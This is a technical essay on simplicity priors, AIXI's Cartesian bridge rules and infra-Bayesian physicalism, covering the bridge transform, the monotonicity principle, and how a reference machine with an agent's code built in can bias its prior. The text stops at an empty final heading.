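# Language dependence and hidden self-privilege in the priors of physicalist agents

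## Priors over programs and the observer-centred bias they can carry

A simplicity prior assigns more probability to hypotheses with shorter descriptions, before any evidence arrives. It is a quantitative form of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest theory that fits the observations. Theories of ideal reasoning agents rely heavily on such priors because an agent that has to learn about an arbitrary world must start with some ranking of all the worlds it might be in, and a ranking by brevity seems not to depend on the agent.

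The length of a description depends on the language it is written in, and someone has to choose that language. A hypothesis that an agent can test must also predict what that agent will observe, so the description tends to include the agent's own position in the world. Self-privilege here means any feature of an agent's hypotheses, prior or decision rule that treats the agent's own vantage point as special. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel designed infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory of agents whose hypotheses describe the world from outside, largely to remove self-privilege. The problem is easiest to see in the older theory they were reacting to.

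### Programs as hypotheses

A Turing machine is an idealized computer that reads a string of bits and writes another. A universal machine can imitate all the others. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) defines it as a machine for which every Turing machine T has a fixed prefix p, such that the universal machine, given p followed by any input x, produces what T would produce from x alone. The prefix works like an interpreter for a programming language. The reference machine, U, is the universal machine a theorist chooses for measuring descriptions. The description complexity of a string x, written K_U(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U output x. A million zeros have low complexity on any ordinary machine, because a short loop prints them. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits.

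Ray Solomonoff used these ideas in the 1960s to define a prior over everything a computer could output. In the notation of *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025), the Solomonoff prior of a string x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over all programs p for which the output of U begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. One can picture someone who types a program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. Any particular program of length ℓ comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), and M(x) is the chance that the resulting output starts with x. To predict the next bit after x, a reasoner divides the prior of the extended string by M(x).

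The rule gives a hypothesis h a weight of about 2^(-K_U(h)). If one hypothesis takes 300 bits to state and a rival takes 310, the shorter one starts with 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight of the longer. The odds shift by a factor of two toward the longer hypothesis with each observation that it predicted with certainty and the shorter one gave a probability of one half. Ten such observations make the two equally probable, and further ones can reverse the initial advantage. A gap of 100 bits corresponds to a factor of about 10^30 and takes a hundred such observations to close.

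A simplicity prior does not rule out a hypothesis merely for being complicated. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives the example of a watch that shows one o'clock. The reading fits equally well with it being one o'clock and with it being three o'clock and the watch being two hours slow. Epicurus advised keeping every theory consistent with the data, but that rule alone would make the watch useless. A simplicity prior keeps both theories and gives the slow watch less weight, since its description has an extra part. The treatise also gives a bound on prediction error. If the true sequence of observations comes from a deterministic hypothesis with prior weight w, the probability that the reasoner assigns to wrong next observations, added up over all time, is at most ln(1/w). For a true hypothesis of 1,000 bits, this bound is about 693.

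No algorithm can compute M exactly; a computer can only approximate it from below. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, points out that the guarantee of universal reliability follows from the mixture's dominance, meaning that it gives every hypothesis in the class some positive weight. He doubts that Occam's razor adds anything to that explanation. The harm from a biased prior therefore lies in what an agent believes and does after a limited amount of data. He also reports that many see the choice of universal machine as a main challenge for the theory, even though any two such machines agree on all description lengths up to a constant.

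### AIXI and its bridge rules

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, turned Solomonoff's predictor into an agent called AIXI, which has become the standard formal model of an ideal learner. In each cycle, the agent takes an action and the environment returns a percept, made up of an observation and a numerical reward. AIXI's hypotheses are all the programs that take in a sequence of actions and return a sequence of percepts, each weighted by its length as above. The agent discards the programs that conflict with its history and picks the action with the highest expected total reward under the rest. No other agent achieves a higher expected reward under this prior, as Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI*, though another agent may well do better in a particular environment. Hutter described AIXI as a theory without adjustable parameters, but this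 is true only once someone has fixed the reference machine.

In Hutter's diagram, the agent and the environment are two Turing machines that share an action tape and a percept tape, and each also has a private work tape. Such an agent is called Cartesian because a fixed boundary separates it from the world, and it states its hypotheses in terms of its own actions and observations. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) repeat a common comparison with someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not suppose that the game is simulating him. Nothing in the game can overwrite the player's method of choosing actions. AIXI cannot drop the assumption that it is separate from its environment, because it is uncomputable and all its hypotheses are computable, so none of them contains AIXI. *Embedded Agency*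 (2019) uses the term "naturalized induction" for the open problem of how an agent can include a model of itself in its model of the world.

The Cartesian boundary adds bits to a hypothesis. In Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explains that for a Cartesian agent the laws of physics alone are not a valid hypothesis. An equation for quantum fields contains no camera or pixels, and it doesn't predict what an eye will see when the head turns two degrees to the right. To make predictions, the program also needs a bridge rule, which translates between physical states and the agent's observations and actions. Physicists admire their theories for being short, but the bridge rule has to pick out one device in the universe and describe how its sensors respond, and Kosoy calls the result "monstrous" by comparison.

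Suppose, with invented numbers, that the laws and the rest of the physics take 1,000 bits and the bridge rule takes 5,000. The true hypothesis then has a prior weight of 2^(−6,000), and five sixths of the exponent comes from facts about where the agent sits and how its sensors work. The prior therefore ranks hypotheses mostly by how easily they connect to one observer, rather than by the simplicity of their laws, which Occam's razor was supposed to favour.

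The extra bits needed for a bridge rule are finite in number and matter little for pure prediction. By the bound that Rathmanner and Hutter give, 5,000 extra bits add at most about 3,466 to the total probability of error over the agent's whole existence, and a camera supplies far more than 5,000 bits of data in a second. Extra bits can matter more for an agent that has to act. A lock with an n-bit code adds only n bits to the description of a world, yet an agent that learns nothing from a wrong guess except that it was wrong may need 2^n attempts to open it. Bridge rules also differ in length between hypotheses, which favours those where a short rule is enough to read off the agent's observations. Some of these hypotheses are strange, such as the hypothesis that the agent lives in a simulation.

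Moving the agent's actions inside the model does not solve the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes an "embedded Bayesian agent" whose hypotheses cover the agent and its environment jointly. Wyeth and Hutter analyse an agent of this kind, joint AIXI, which applies the universal prior to the whole interleaved sequence of actions and percepts. They prove that for some adversarially chosen action sequences its predictor fails to learn an environment that only returns each action as the percept, although a normalized version of the prior does learn deterministic environments. It is unknown whether joint AIXI itself would ever choose such actions. The form of its hypotheses matters more here than how well it learns. They are still distributions over one agent's history, so a theory of physics would need the same translation before it could count as one of them.

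### The covered camera

Kosoy's favourite illustration of the resulting bias is a towel thrown over an AI system's camera, which turns every pixel black. Two programs fit everything the system has observed up to that moment. One consists of ordinary physics and a bridge rule. The other adds a clause saying that the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, changes from the moment all pixels are black.

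A physicist would dismiss the second program immediately, but a Cartesian agent has to consider it because the extra clause is so short. The agent's hypotheses already output pixel values, so the condition "all pixels are black" takes a handful of symbols, and the new value takes a few more. (Filan remarks that the new constant might even be a simpler number.) If the clause adds 10 bits, the second program starts with 1/1,024 of the ordinary program's weight. A realistic figure would be higher than 10 bits, but the argument only requires the clause to be short compared with the bridge rule.

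As long as the camera has never gone dark, the two programs predict exactly the same observations, so Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same factor at every step. The ratio is still 1/1,024 after a million hours of video. When a technician is about to put the lens cap on for the first time, the agent assigns a probability of roughly one in a thousand that electromagnetism is about to change.

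The same exception is much longer when stated in the vocabulary of physics, which has no variable for pixels. The clause must single out this camera from all the matter in the universe, identify its sensor elements, and specify which of their physical states count as dark. This is much the same information as the bridge rule contains. If specifying it takes 5,000 bits, the whole exception takes 5,010 bits and its relative weight falls to 2^(−5,010), which is too small for any agent to have reason to notice.

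Both versions describe one event and one change in the laws. They differ in complexity because every hypothesis that a Cartesian agent can use already includes a bridge rule, so an exception can refer to the agent's observations without adding complexity. Events that are simple from the agent's point of view therefore become natural places for the laws of nature to break, even though an outside observer would see nothing special about the camera or the towel.

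How much harm this does depends on the situation. The clause is refuted the first time the lens cap goes on and nothing happens, but similar clauses, such as one for an all-white image or one for ten identical frames in a row, remain until they are tested too. The error bound still applies, so the agent cannot go on being badly wrong about such events forever. Its mistakes occur in situations that are new to it and easy to describe in terms of its sensors, such as the first failure of a sensor, and some decisions made then cannot be undone.

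### An agent without origins

Kosoy argues that the same boundary also prevents a Cartesian agent from using its own origins as evidence for a theory. People accept the theory of evolution partly because it explains the existence of creatures like themselves, and they then apply it elsewhere, for instance to predict that heavy use of antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria. A Cartesian agent cannot reason this way because it defines everything in terms of its own experiences, so its framework has no place for events that came before its existence or led to it.

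Suppose an agent like this one had an even chance of arising under one theory and a 1 in 1,000 chance under another. For someone who counts the agent's existence as evidence, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by 500. For a Cartesian agent the factor is 1, because its evidence is the list of percepts, and every program in its hypothesis class is by construction something that sends percepts to the agent. Every hypothesis therefore gives the agent's existence a probability of one.

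Kosoy puts the point more strongly than the formalism requires. A program that simulates billions of years of history before the first percept is a valid AIXI hypothesis, and if it is the shortest way to predict photographs of fossils, the agent will come to favour it. The agent can therefore believe in evolution as an account of fossils, but it cannot treat its own presence as one more thing to be explained. How much one's own existence should count as evidence is a hard question for any agent, and *Embedded Agency* lists reasoning about how many copies of oneself exist among the unsolved problems for agents that are part of their world. The question does not arise for a Cartesian agent. For the same reason, such an agent has no natural way to represent its own destruction or someone changing its code.

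### Knightian uncertainty and worst-case choice

A further difficulty is that an agent cannot hold a complete description of a world that contains it. The exact truth will therefore not be among its hypotheses, and the guarantee quoted above no longer applies, because it assumes that the truth has some positive weight. Infra-Bayesianism, the theory of uncertainty on which Kosoy and Appel built, addresses this by allowing hypotheses that leave parts of the world unspecified. It uses Knightian uncertainty, which is represented by a set of probability distributions with no weights among them, and the agent judges each choice by its worst case across the set.

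*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which an agent must choose between two slot machines. The first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and otherwise they pay nothing. An unknown and possibly hostile mechanism resets the probabilities within these ranges before every round, so past results don't help predict the next one. A Bayesian agent must put a prior on the ranges before it can act, and its choice depends on that prior. If the prior is concentrated on 0.7 for the first machine and 0.4 for the second, the agent chooses the first. The worst-case agent needs no prior here. It compares the lowest expected payoff of each machine, 0.3 and 0.4, and chooses the second, which guarantees an average of at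 least 0.4 whatever the mechanism does.

The guarantee can worsen performance when danger is rare. In another of their experiments, one option sometimes hides a catastrophic loss, and the worst-case agent does not assign a probability to being in a dangerous world. When only 1 percent of worlds were dangerous and the Bayesian agent's prior matched that rate, the median shortfall against the best possible policy was 39.6 for the worst-case agent and 0.4 for the Bayesian. When 99 percent were dangerous but the Bayesian agent's prior was still 1 percent, the shortfalls were 9.6 and about 610.

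Kosoy uses a stream of bits to show the advantage of keeping the set instead of averaging over it to get ordinary probabilities. The even-numbered bits follow a pattern, and the odd-numbered bits follow a rule that the agent has not thought of. A Bayesian agent must guess how the odd bits behave, for example that they are fair coin flips. If the guess is wrong, updating on the odd bits can keep the agent from settling on the right pattern for the even ones. A set-valued hypothesis can state the pattern for the even bits and allow anything for the odd ones, so the agent gets the full benefit of that partial knowledge.

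An infra-Bayesian agent can consider many hypotheses, each a set of distributions, and assign ordinary prior weights to them. Using sets therefore does not fully replace priors, because the agent still needs a way to choose those weights.

### What remains to be chosen

Infra-Bayesian physicalism combines this treatment of uncertainty with a change in what the hypotheses describe. Kosoy told Filan that a hypothesis should describe the universe from a bird's-eye view, and that the agent, which knows its own source code, should then search that universe for the places where the code is running. The agent should expect to observe the inputs that the code receives there. Nobody then has to write a separate bridge rule into each hypothesis, and if the theory works as intended, this also removes the low-complexity exception for the covered camera.

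Even if an agent's hypotheses take no one's point of view, three remaining choices could introduce an observer-centred bias. Someone must choose the reference machine used to measure the length of a hypothesis, choose the prior that assigns weights based on those lengths or on something else, and specify G, the program that the agent looks for in the world and counts as itself.

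## How an infra-Bayesian physicalist agent finds itself in the world it models

Kosoy and Appel give their agent hypotheses about a physical world and about the outputs of programs, and they derive from each hypothesis which programs that world runs. The agent finds itself by checking whether its own code, G, is among them. Most of the mathematics goes into making the phrase "the world runs this program" precise. (Kosoy later renamed the theory Formal Computational Realism.)

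### Programs, physical states and a joint belief

The designer starts with a finite set of programs, R, and a finite list of possible outputs. A computational universe assigns one output to every program in R, and Γ is the set of all such assignments. If R contains three programs that each output 0 or 1, Γ has 2^3 = 8 elements. Only one of the eight is mathematically correct, but an agent with limited computing power does not know which. Some programs never halt, so they have no output. Kosoy told Filan that this turned out not to matter, because a computational universe can assign such a program an output anyway and no observation will ever contradict it.

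Φ is a finite set of physical states, where each state is a whole history of the universe rather than a snapshot. Each hypothesis has its own Φ, so one may describe the world in terms of tennis balls and people and another in terms of quantum fields, but all hypotheses share the same Γ.

The third ingredient, Θ, is a joint belief about computational universes and physical states, and the connection between the two makes it useful. Someone who types 7 × 9 into a calculator without knowing the product is uncertain about both the product and which digits will light up. These uncertainties are linked because the digits will show the product. Kosoy calls such a connection entanglement. The designer does not have to specify the right entanglement in advance, because the prior covers hypotheses with many different entanglements, and some with none, and the agent's observations help determine which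 of them matter.

Formally, Θ is a set of contributions. A contribution θ gives a non-negative weight to every pair (y, x) of a computational universe y and a physical state x, and its weights add up to at most 1. If they add up to exactly 1, it is an ordinary probability distribution. Θ must contain at least one of those. It must also contain all mixtures and limits of its members and, for each member, every contribution with smaller weights. The set expresses Knightian uncertainty, so the agent evaluates a loss f by its worst case:

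Θ(f) = max Σ θ(y, x) f(y, x),

where the sum runs over all pairs and the maximum over all θ in Θ. The contributions with missing weight make no difference to the worst case of a non-negative loss, but the next step needs them.

### The bridge transform

Kosoy told Filan that, informally, a universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different. If the world would look the same, there is no reason to think the universe runs the program. A multiplication meets this criterion if a calculator displays its product, but not if nobody performs it and no arrangement of objects reflects it.

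To express this, Kosoy and Appel add a third component to each pair, a subset α of Γ containing the computational universes that the physical state leaves open. The state settles nothing about any program if α is all of Γ, and everything if α contains only y. The world runs a program when the program has the same output in every member of α, and that output is then a manifest fact. A state might also settle that two programs have the same output without settling what the output is.

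The bridge transform of Θ, written Br(Θ), is the set of all contributions θ on triples (y, α, x) that satisfy two conditions:

1. θ(y, α, x) > 0 only if y ∈ α.
2. For every map s: Γ → Γ, pr(χ · s\_\*θ) ∈ Θ.

The first condition requires the actual computational universe to be among those left open. A physical state cannot settle something false.

The second condition is a substitution test, in which s_\* replaces y with s(y) in every triple and leaves α and x unchanged. Multiplying by χ removes the weight of any triple where s(y) is outside α. Then pr drops α and sums the remaining weight for each pair of computational universe and physical state. The result must be a contribution that Θ allows. For example, if α contains both y and y′, swapping one for the other while holding the physical state fixed must not produce a contribution that Θ excludes. If it does, α is too large, and the state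 carries more information about the programs than α reflects.

The identity map is one of the maps s, so every θ in the transform must belong to Θ once α is dropped. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism proofs part I* also proves the converse, so dropping α gives back exactly Θ. The transform therefore adds a belief about which programs run without changing any belief about physics or mathematics. The proof uses a contribution in which α contains only y. Any substitution that changes y then deletes the weight, so this contribution always passes the test. Every hypothesis is therefore compatible with the world running every program in R, which causes problems later.

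### One program with two possible outputs

Suppose R contains a single program that outputs 0 or 1, and the world can be in one of two physical states, a and b. If the output is 0, a has probability 0.9 and b has probability 0.1. If the output is 1, a has probability 0.3 and b has probability 0.7. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about the output. Does this world run the program?

The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Here it is (0.6 + 0.6)/2 = 0.6. The distributions share the smaller probability in each state, 0.3 in a and 0.1 in b, for a total of 0.4. The appendix proves that the maximum probability that such a program is not run equals 1 minus the total variation distance, which is also 0.4.

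One can check this by hand. The following contribution assumes that the actual output is 0:

| Set α of outputs left open | Weight in state a | Weight in state b |
|---|---|---|
| {0, 1}, so the program is not run | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| {0}, so the program is run | 0.6 | 0 |

Without α, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, as the hypothesis requires for output 0. Substituting 1 for 0 eliminates the second row, because 1 is not in {0}, and the first row leaves weights of 0.3 and 0.1 on output 1. The hypothesis allows up to 0.3 and 0.7 for that output, so the contribution passes.

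No contribution can do better. Let w be the total weight in state a for which both outputs remain open. Substituting 0 everywhere moves all of w onto output 0, where the limit is 0.9. Substituting 1 everywhere moves it onto output 1, where the limit is 0.3, so w is at most 0.3. By the same argument, the corresponding weight in state b is at most 0.1.

The number can be read physically. The world behaves as if the program runs with probability 0.6 and its output sets the state, a for 0 and b for 1. With the remaining probability of 0.4, it behaves as if the program doesn't run and the state is a three times in four and b once in four. Together, these cases reproduce both original distributions. The probability that the program doesn't run can be as high as 1 if the two distributions coincide, but it must be 0 if they have no state in common. Here the 0.4 is only an upper limit, because the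 transform also includes the contribution in which the program always runs. The hypothesis therefore allows any probability of not running from 0 to 0.4.

### Why a single probability distribution is not enough

The transform becomes useless if the agent has an ordinary Bayesian belief about the output. Suppose the agent gives each output a probability of one half. Its hypothesis is then a single distribution, together with the smaller contributions below it. In that distribution, output 0 has a weight of 0.45 in state a and 0.05 in state b, and output 1 has a weight of 0.15 in state a and 0.35 in state b.

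Take a complete probability distribution in the transform, and suppose it puts even 0.01 on the case where the output is 0, the state is a and both outputs remain open. Substitute 1 for 0. That 0.01 is added to the 0.15 already on output 1 in state a, and the sum, 0.16, exceeds the limit. The weight must therefore be zero. The same reasoning works for any number of programs, and it doesn't use the physical probabilities at all. Even if the output makes no difference to the physical state, every complete distribution in the transform has the world running the program. (Contributions that have lost weight elsewhere can avoid this.)

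The Knightian hypothesis avoids this problem because it contains one distribution with full weight on output 0 and another with full weight on output 1. A substitution can turn one into the other without exceeding any limit. A Bayesian has already fixed how much weight each output gets, so it cannot ask what the world would look like if the output were different. Kosoy summarizes this by saying that, for such a reasoner, the answer to whether the universe is running 2 + 2 is always yes. The theory therefore needs the sets of distributions it takes from infra-Bayesianism.

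### Where the agent is

G takes a history of actions and observations and returns an action. R must include the computation G(h) for every history h the agent might have, or several programs per history if encoding an action takes more than one symbol. Finding the agent in a world then means applying the bridge transform to these computations.

In Kosoy's example for Filan, the agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It considers the computation in which G receives "red room" as input and decides which hand to lift. If the physical world depends on whether the output is "left" or "right", the world runs G on that input, and the hypothesis predicts the red room. If the world also runs G on "green room", the hypothesis predicts both experiences, in separate branches.

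Ten machines that run G on the same input make the same computational facts manifest as one machine, so the criterion does not count copies. Kosoy defends this by asking how one would decide what counts as a separate copy. Two servers in separate rooms look like two copies, but the number is less clear for two servers side by side, or for one server that computes every byte twice to catch errors. If the number of copies mattered, the thickness of a machine's wires might matter too.

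Kosoy and Appel also check the construction against the older framework. They translate a Cartesian hypothesis into a physicalist one by letting Γ be the set of all policies the agent could have and letting the physical states be complete sequences of actions and observations. Under the transform, G then runs on exactly the histories that occur, and a selfish agent's expected loss is the same as in the Cartesian theory. The result applies to environments that react only to what the agent actually does. If something in the environment simulates the agent in a situation that never arises, the two theories can give different results, because a physicalist agent counts being simulated as an experience.

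### Losses and policies

The agent's loss function cannot simply be a function of the physical state, because Φ differs from one hypothesis to the next. An agent that wants paperclips would need a rule for finding paperclips in quantum fields. This would be another bridge rule, with the same defect as the one for the camera, because a hypothesis could add, with little added complexity, that the fine-structure constant doubles when all paperclips are red.

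Kosoy and Appel therefore define the loss L(y, α) on computational facts alone, meaning what the programs output and which of those outputs the world settles. A selfish agent's loss depends on which inputs the world runs G on. A paperclip maximizer needs a model of physics in which "paperclip" is defined, and it wants the world to run simulations of that model that contain many paperclips. Kosoy accepts that such an agent doesn't distinguish a thing from a simulation of it. She told Filan that some people would find this objectionable and others liberating.

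A policy π assigns an action to every history. To evaluate it, the agent keeps only those contributions in the transform that put all their weight on pairs (y, α) in which G acts as π prescribes. Kosoy and Appel impose this only on histories the agent has actually lived through, a restriction they call "fair". The policy's loss is the worst case over the contributions that are left:

L\_pol(π, ζ) = max Σ θ(y, α) L(y, α).

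Here ζ is the prior, which gives each hypothesis a weight. The agent applies the transform to each hypothesis separately, drops the physical states, and averages the results with the weights from ζ. Averaging before applying the transform can lose information about which programs run. Suppose a physical bit always equals a program's output under one hypothesis and is always the opposite under another. The world runs the program under both hypotheses. If the agent first averaged them with equal weights, the bit would be 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the output, and the evidence that the program runs would be lost. The appendix proves that averaging first never adds information about what runs.

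The one-program example becomes a complete decision problem if the program is G itself, making a single choice. Suppose the loss is 1 if the world does not run G, 0.2 if it runs G and the output is 0, and 0.5 if it runs G and the output is 1 (these values are invented). In the worst case, the probability that G does not run is 0.4. Choosing 0 then has an expected loss of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52, and choosing 1 has an expected loss of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70, so the agent chooses 0.

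The same arithmetic explains how an agent can learn from its observations, and from its own existence, without explicitly applying Bayes' rule. Suppose the prior gives equal weight to a world that certainly runs G and a world whose state does not depend on G. The expected losses are then 0.60 for choosing 0 and 0.75 for choosing 1. The second world adds 0.5 to both totals, so the difference comes entirely from the first. In the same way, an agent in a red room will act mostly on the hypotheses under which the world runs it on the input "red room". The other hypotheses stay in the prior but have little effect on the policy's output for that input.

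How well such an agent learns is still an open question. Kosoy told Filan that she expected at least a simple guarantee. If the agent can run an experiment that reveals which universe it is in, with almost no loss, it should do as well as if it had known from the start. The original work did not prove such a bound, and the lack of a theory of learning was still the largest gap in the framework in 2025.

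### Relabelling the computational universes

The definition of the bridge transform implies that the transform does not depend on the labels of Γ's elements, provided Γ is finite.

Let σ be a one-to-one map from Γ to itself, which gives each computational universe the name of another. Applied to a hypothesis, σ moves the weight on (y, x) to (σ(y), x). Applied to a triple, it also renames every member of α. The claim is that

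Br(σΘ) = σBr(Θ),

so that relabelling a hypothesis and then transforming it gives the same result as transforming it and then relabelling.

Any θ in Br(Θ) still meets the first condition after relabelling, because σ(y) is in σ(α) exactly when y is in α. For the second condition, let s be any map and define t(y) = σ⁻¹(s(σ(y))), which converts y to its new label, applies s and converts back. Substituting with s after the relabelling deletes the same weight as substituting with t before it, and the two results differ only in their labels. The original θ meets the second condition for every map, including t, so the relabelled θ meets it for s. The same argument with σ⁻¹ proves the other direction.

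The proof depends on condition 2 covering all maps from Γ to itself. If Kosoy and Appel had required only the substitutions that some short program can carry out, t might not be on the list even though s was, and the verdict about which programs run could change with the labels. With all maps covered, two designers who encode the same outputs differently, or list the same programs in a different order, get the same verdicts once the labels are translated. In the one-program example, swapping the names of the two outputs swaps the distributions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.7), but their overlap is still 0.4.

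The definition of the transform uses Γ, Φ and Θ, but no reference machine, actions, observations or G. The agent's code enters only afterwards, when someone asks about the manifest facts that concern G. So, at least in the finite case, the transform is not the source of any observer-centred bias that may remain in the theory.

This invariance has two limits. First, it holds only if the hypothesis is relabelled together with Γ, and the relabelled hypothesis may be longer or shorter than the original in a given language, so a simplicity prior may give it a different weight. Second, the proof above does not carry over to every σ when the set of programs is infinite. In notes from January 2023, Kosoy reported that defining the transform for an infinite Γ takes more structure than a topology, which specifies which computational universes lie close together. She proposed admitting only maps in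 which each new output depends on finitely many old ones and each old output affects finitely many new ones, and an arbitrary relabelling can violate that restriction.

### The monotonicity principle

Every hypothesis is compatible with the world running every program. The appendix proves the stronger result that if a contribution belongs to the transform, so does any version of it that moves weight to smaller sets α, in which the physical state determines more about what programs output. An agent can therefore become certain that a program runs, but never that it doesn't. Kosoy's explanation is that any description of the world might be coarse. There could be finer structure beneath the quantum fields that runs further programs, and the coarse description can't rule that out.

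Combined with worst-case choice, this restricts what an agent can want. Suppose the loss is 1 if the world runs a simulation of someone suffering, and 0 otherwise. The worst case always includes the simulation, so the expected loss is 1 under every policy and the agent has no reason to prevent it. An agent can properly base its choices only on losses that stay the same or fall as more programs run. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle. It means that a selfish agent must treat death as the worst possible outcome, and that extra copies of the agent, however miserable, can never make things worse. It also means that no agent can prefer a world's absence to its existence, however bad that world is.

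Most people can imagine such a world. Kosoy described the principle to Filan as the weirdest and most controversial part of the framework. In 2021, she and Appel suggested that humans may not be perfect physicalists, or that the formalism may be flawed. They also mentioned an easy workaround, keeping only the contributions that imply as little as possible about which computations run, but they expected it to interfere with learning.

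Kosoy later returned to that idea, and Marcus Ogren published a full treatment of it in 2025 under the name "conservative bridge transform". The construction starts with the original transform and keeps only its maximal elements, the contributions whose weight cannot move to any larger α. It then applies every substitution s to these, deleting weight as before, and adds the mixtures, limits and smaller contributions. In effect, a program does not run unless the hypothesis requires it to. In the one-program example, every complete probability distribution in the new transform assigns a probability of exactly 0.4 to the program not running, where the original allowed anything from 0 to 0.4. The monotonicity principle no longer holds, so an agent can have a loss function that counts a running program as bad. The new transform is still invariant under relabelling, because it also uses all maps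 s and compares sets α only by inclusion.

The new version loses a property of the original transform, under which an agent that narrows down its hypothesis also narrows down its beliefs about which programs run. Ogren gives a counterexample for the new version with two computational universes and one physical state. An agent that doesn't know which universe is correct concludes that physics has no connection with computation, so α contains both. If it then learns that the first universe is correct, it concludes that α contains only the first, a possibility it had previously excluded. The original transform never excluded that possibility. Kosoy thinks part of the old principle still holds for learning, because evidence can show that a program runs but can't show with confidence that one does not.

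The revision also removes Φ from the definition of a hypothesis. Ogren defines hypotheses directly on pairs (y, α) and requires them to pass the substitution test themselves. He proves that every such hypothesis is the conservative bridge transform of some belief about programs and physical states, so a physical description remains one way to build a hypothesis.

### What the designer still has to supply

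The result of the bridge transform depends on the inputs the designer chooses, including the set of programs. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy, 2021) compares three ways of treating a second group of programs when asking whether the world runs the first group. Counting the second group's outputs as part of mathematics is at least as informative as counting them as part of the physical state, and ignoring them is the least informative. The other choices in the table affect steps before or after the transform.

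| Choice | What the designer specifies | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| R | The programs whose outputs the agent reasons about | Γ, and through it every hypothesis and every set α |
| ζ | A weight for each physicalist hypothesis | The average over the transformed hypotheses |
| Language of ζ | The reference machine that measures the length of a hypothesis, if ζ is a simplicity prior | The weights in ζ |
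| G | The program that the agent counts as itself | The evaluation of policies, and the loss function of a selfish agent |
| Action and observation sets | What G can receive as input and return as output | The histories, and the policies the agent can compare |
| L | A loss for each combination of outputs and manifest facts | The worst-case expectation that ranks the policies |

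## How a choice of reference machine can favour the observer

The bridge transform does not depend on a reference machine, but the prior ζ does whenever the agent weights its hypotheses by simplicity. On some reference machines, the agent's own code adds almost nothing to a hypothesis's complexity, and the covered-camera error comes back. Theorists usually treat the dependence on the machine as harmless because the invariance theorem limits how much complexity can differ between two machines, but that limit is loose enough to allow these cases.

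### The invariance theorem

For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

for every string x. The constant depends on the two machines but not on the string.

V is universal, so it has a prefix v that makes it simulate U. Given v followed by the shortest program for x on U, V outputs x, so K_V(x) is at most K_U(x) + ℓ(v). Likewise, U has a prefix u that makes it simulate V, so K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) + ℓ(u). The length of the longer prefix serves as c.

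Similarly, according to *Realism about the external world* (2026), the Solomonoff priors of two machines differ by at most a constant factor on every string. Theorists therefore regard the choice of machine as largely insignificant and prove only theorems that hold for every choice. For weights of 2^(−K_U(h)), scaled to add up to 1, *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) puts the factor at no more than 4^c. Differences in length and the scaling each contribute a factor of at most 2^c.

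The constant c that bounds the difference in complexity between two universal machines depends on both machines, and no single value works for all pairs. Let x be a string whose complexity on U is N. Let V be a machine that prints x when its input is the single bit 0, and runs U on p when its input is 1p. V is universal, and no string's shortest description is more than one bit longer on V than on U. But the complexity of x drops from N on U to 1 on V, and N can be arbitrarily large.

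Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, expects the constant to be of reasonable size for natural machines. He considers a length of 100 reasonable, and perhaps even 2^30 (about a billion), but not 2^500. A constant c of a million bits would be acceptable on this scale, although 4^c would then have more than 600,000 digits.

In this example, moving from U to V adds at most one bit to any description, but moving from V to U can add about N bits. Someone who checked only the move from U to V would wrongly conclude that the two machines are almost the same.

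### A machine with the agent's code built in

The same trick works with G, the agent's own source code, in place of x. Give U a second, read-only input tape, and write K_U(x|y) for the length of the shortest program that outputs x when y is on that tape. The biased machine U' reads one bit and then behaves as follows:

- given 1p, it runs U on p with the second tape empty;
- given 0p, it runs U on p with G on the second tape.

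The next steps are a derivation from these definitions, not a published theorem about physicalist agents. U' is universal, because any program for U still works with a 1 in front of it. For the same reason no description grows by more than one bit. The shortest program for x on U' starts with whichever bit leads to the shorter remainder, so

K_U'(x) = 1 + min(K_U(x), K_U(x|G)).

A program can always ignore the second tape, at the price of a short instruction of d bits that depends only on U. K_U(x|G) is therefore at most K_U(x) + d, and it follows that

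K_U(x|G) + 1 − d ≤ K_U'(x) ≤ K_U(x|G) + 1.

Up to a small constant, complexity on U' is complexity on U given the agent's code. If we choose a program's bits by tossing a coin, half of all attempts start with a 1 and reproduce the prior of U exactly, while the other half start with a 0 and produce a prior in which specifying G takes no extra bits.

An agent that measures simplicity on U' must contain a description of U', which itself contains the agent's code. Such an agent can be written without circularity because Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can work with its own complete text.

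A designer could arrive at U' with good intentions. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) recommend measuring simplicity relative to an "information vantage point", all the information a reasoner already has access to. In their example, an AI program reaches the outside world through a command line, and its vantage point includes the storage devices that hold its own code. They point out that one can build any finite body of such information into another universal machine. Hutter had earlier proposed something similar, giving a hypothesis ν the weight 2^(−K(ν|y)), where y is background knowledge. U' is the special case in which y is G.

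An engineer who wants good predictions has strong reason to build everything she knows into the vantage point, including the agent's code. Ebtekar and colleagues measure error by log loss, the sum of the logarithms of 1/q, where q is the probability that the predictor gave to each bit that actually came next. They prove that, up to a constant, a rival can achieve a lower total only to the extent that its code holds information about the data that the vantage point lacks.

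### The covered camera on two machines

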